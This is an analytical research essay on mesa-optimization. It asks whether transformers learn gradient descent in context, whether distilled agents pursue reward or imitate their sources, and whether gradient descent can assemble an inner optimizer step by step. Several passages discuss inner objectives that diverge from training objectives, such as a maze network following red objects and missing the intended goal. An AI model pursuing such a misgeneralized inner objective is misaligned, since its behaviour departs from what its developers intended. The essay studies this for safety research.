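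"Vacuous" nevertheless seems too strong. The network minimizes a different function for each prompt. For example, $(1,2)$ gives $\frac12(w-2)^2$, and $(1,-3)$ gives $\frac12(w+3)^2$. Any quadratic function of the coefficients that has a minimum equals the squared error on some set of examples, up to a constant. A deep network that handled all such prompts would therefore be a general solver for quadratic problems, and we could predict its answers from knowing that it minimizes squared error. Trained transformers do this accurately only near their training data, but that is a limit on how well they optimize.

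An experimenter could also make the loss part of the prompt. Suppose every input is 1, the targets are 0, 0 and 6, and a marker sets the exponent $p$ in $\sum_i|w-y_i|^p$. The best coefficient $w$ is 2 for $p=2$, about 2.49 for $p=3$ and about 2.65 for $p=4$. A network trained only on exponents 2 and 4 might have learned two formulas and a way to switch between them. If it gave the right answers for an exponent of 3 on many prompts, and not just an average of its answers for 2 and 4 (2.33 here), it would come closer to meeting nostalgebraist's criterion.

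Transformers trained to predict sequences are an odder case. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) describes mesa-optimization as a forward pass that constructs an internal objective its programmers never specified. The proposed mechanism fits this description well, since the network was trained only to predict the next element but apparently learned to fit a linear map to all neighbouring pairs. It meets davidad's criterion if we accept procedures that approximate least squares by solving for a preconditioned input. When the task changed to regression, though, the network seems to have kept fitting every pair, including the meaningless ones. Its inner objective matched the training objective on the training data but not on the new task. An extra token improved the results, but it only separated the examples, so it changed the data and not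 the kind of loss.

Rising returns can't show whether an algorithm-distilled agent meets davidad's criterion, because they don't reveal what the agent computes. nostalgebraist's criterion is easier to test, since an experimenter can change the rewards in the context. If each reward $r$ in a bandit record became $1-r$, an agent that had learned the upper-confidence rule should start to favour the worst arm. In Dark Room, one square could give a reward of 1 per step and another a reward of 3. An agent that merely returns to the first reward it finds will often stay on the square that gives 1.

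In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski points out that the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection, which means searching among candidates, and excludes control processes such as thermostats. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that the most useful definition doesn't require explicit search. A distilled agent that steers towards reward fits this wider definition better than a regression layer does. But a controller needn't represent its objective anywhere, so an observer may have to infer one, and several may fit equally well.

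### Fitting data and choosing by consequences

Another objection in the thread was that most functions are safe to optimize. A regression transformer adjusts coefficients to fit examples already in its prompt. It doesn't calculate what will happen once someone reads its prediction. Worries about mesa-optimizers are usually about systems that choose actions for their expected effects. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, introduces the term with a model that searches for a good answer by planning.

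Fitting can be part of choosing an action. If a number $x$ describes each action and the fitted coefficient is 2, the model predicts a reward of 2 for $x=1$ and 6 for $x=3$. A regression learner becomes a simple decision-maker if it also compares these predictions and picks the action with the larger one. The regression and sequence experiments lack this comparison, as do the networks that learned temporal-difference updates, which estimate values under a fixed policy.

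The safety question doesn't depend entirely on whether a network contains an internal optimizer, because a network can competently do the wrong thing without searching. In the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, a network could follow red objects and miss the blue doors by using a fixed rule such as "turn towards red".

### Whose objective a distilled agent pursues

Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict what a learning agent would do next. The transformer might have acquired the objective of earning reward, as the source agent was trained to do, or of acting as the source agent would, or some other objective. The first two lead to different actions whenever the source agent is slow to learn. Suppose one reward has already revealed the goal, but the source agent would reach it in only 30% of its next episodes. A transformer that sought reward would go straight to the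 goal, while a perfect imitator would reach it only 30% of the time.

The limited evidence favours imitation. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) report in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that distilled models inherit their sources' suboptimal behaviour, mainly because the source algorithms update gradually. They had to add planning, in which the model simulates possible outcomes before it acts, so that it could depart from what the source would do. This doesn't show that a distilled agent represents "act like the source" as a goal, since it may have only the habits that made its predictions accurate.

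An agent that simulates a learner is itself learning from reward if the simulated learner's value estimates control what the agent does next, just as a program that simulates a calculator really does add. The simulation still matters when the network is also uncertain about which learner it is simulating. Suppose the training records come from two kinds of source, one that succeeds 90% of the time after ten episodes and one that succeeds only 30% of the time. An imitator that happens to start badly has evidence that it is continuing a slow learner's record, so it should predict more failures and then produce them. An agent that optimized for reward would treat the same failures as information about the task. An experimenter could distinguish the two by starting the agent with either a slow learner's record or a fast learner's record, where both contain the same information about the goal.

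In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that imitation can produce a long-term learner in practice. He imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learner for video games, improve from random play over a million iterations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computation could consider every possible program and would find the Q-network's learning algorithm, but a transformer can only find the forward pass that comes closest. After training, it would have to reproduce with its activations what the Q-network achieved through many weight changes. Byrnes accepts, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that in-context learning can imitate a small number of updates.

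A commenter pointed out that a transformer with $D$ layers can take at most about $D$ gradient steps in sequence, however long its context. But it can sometimes match the result of many more steps. Fu and colleagues' 12-layer network did as well on regression as 2,000 steps of gradient descent, because linear problems have shortcuts. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for training a deep Q-network. Another commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them in later passes. Byrnes answered that notes about wholly new concepts would be as hard for the frozen network to understand as a textbook on them. Standard algorithm distillation doesn't allow such notes, since the agent's context contains only observations, actions and rewards.

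Byrnes also suggests a simple experiment: train the transformer on records that stop well before the source has found its best strategy, then see whether the transformer goes on to discover better strategies that it never saw. Learning faster than the source isn't enough. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to find a video-game boss's weak point, and then beats the boss in five minutes, has learned about the boss but not necessarily how to learn. A commenter first thought that the agent Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained had passed this test, but later conceded having misread the graph. Byrnes was also unconvinced by that agent's transfer to new control tasks, partly because the paper lacked a baseline such as a random policy. The cut-off experiment would need a task where the better strategy differs from those in the records, because in Dark Room an agent could beat its records just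 by making fewer mistakes on the way to a goal it had already found.

### Botvinick and learning "out of thin air"

An earlier forum exchange was about whether this kind of learning should surprise anyone. Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, had said in an interview that when his group trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, a second learning algorithm emerged "out of thin air". According to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the group concluded that three conditions are enough for this to happen: a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid.

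Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. Each episode was a new bandit problem, so the best policy had to remember earlier rewards. For example, if two arms give a reward of 1 on 80% and 20% of trials, and the better arm is chosen at random in each episode, a policy that ignores its history averages 0.5 per trial, while one that identifies the better arm approaches 0.8. Training selects for reward, so it should find a policy that uses its history. Shah was happy to call this a learning algorithm, but thought readers who already knew the theory had no reason to change their minds.

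Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure, and therefore not really evidence about mesa-optimization. One commenter suggested that the network might use a very simple rule, such as usually picking the image with the highest recent reward. Another replied that researchers in the field believe such networks do far more than this, tracking the statistics an ideal Bayesian learner would need.

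Shah seems right about the incentive. Algorithm distillation and the regression experiments reward learning just as explicitly, so better performance after more examples isn't surprising there either. But an incentive doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Hochreiter and colleagues' ordinary recurrent networks failed where their long short-term memory network succeeded, and regression transformers with too few training tasks learned a lookup. The experiments can show whether training finds a learning algorithm and, if so, which one.

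### Whether small improvements can build an optimizer

The regression result bears on an old argument against mesa-optimization, which holds that half an optimizer may be useless, so gradient descent would never build a whole one. A commenter on Chan's post argued that the result removes a reason to think training wouldn't favour learned optimization, but doesn't show whether the learned optimizers would choose actions based on their consequences.

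Gradient descent on squared error is an unusually easy optimizer to build gradually, because training can benefit from every intermediate stage. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) notes that the gradient descent update is affine, meaning that it multiplies the current coefficients by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A network can therefore learn the update gradually. If a full step would remove the whole error along some direction, a hundredth of a step still lowers the squared error by about 2%. Partial steps in further layers also help. In the two-example problem, one step leaves half the error, and a tenth of a second step cuts the remaining squared error by 10%.

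The difficulty is with parts that help only in combination, such as token binding and the gradient step that uses the pairs. Suppose an algorithm works only through the product of $k$ strengths, each starting at 0.01, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. The time until they reach 1 is then:

| Parts that must work together | Time to form |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |
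| 5 | 333,000 |

Two or three interdependent parts only cause a plateau in training, but five could make the algorithm impossible to learn in any realistic training run. This model is pessimistic because parts are often slightly useful on their own. Gibson and colleagues found this for both halves of an induction head. So whether a larger optimizer can form probably depends more on how many of its parts are useless alone than on how complicated it is.

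A search over plans needs a way to propose plans, predict their results, score them and choose among them. Some of these abilities can be useful on their own, since predicting results helps even a network that never plans. Choosing can also start as a slight preference for better plans. If two plans are worth 1 and 3, picking the better one 51% of the time already gives a slightly higher average than picking at random.

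But a partial search can be worse than no search, which isn't true of a small enough gradient step. Suppose action A gains 1 now and loses 5 on the next move, while action B scores 0 on both. Choosing at random gives −2 on average. Looking one move ahead picks A and gives −4, while looking two moves ahead picks B and gives 0. Training that improved the policy gradually might suppress the one-move search before a two-move search could develop. The number of plans also grows quickly, with four actions and five moves giving 1,024, and a network has only a fixed number of layers to compare them.

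Planning that works backwards from a goal avoids this problem, because it helps first in the states one move away, then in those two moves away, so every extension is useful. Fang and Rajan's maze networks may do something like this. But the task also has to reward planning. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 work, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where following simple rules is enough to play perfectly and an inner optimizer would add nothing. Distilling an agent from a source that doesn't plan also gives it little incentive to plan, so the fact that Son and colleagues built planning in by design doesn't show that training couldn't have produced it. A fairer test would train networks on tasks that reward looking one, two or three moves ahead, and check copies saved during training to see whether deeper search ever develops from shallower search.
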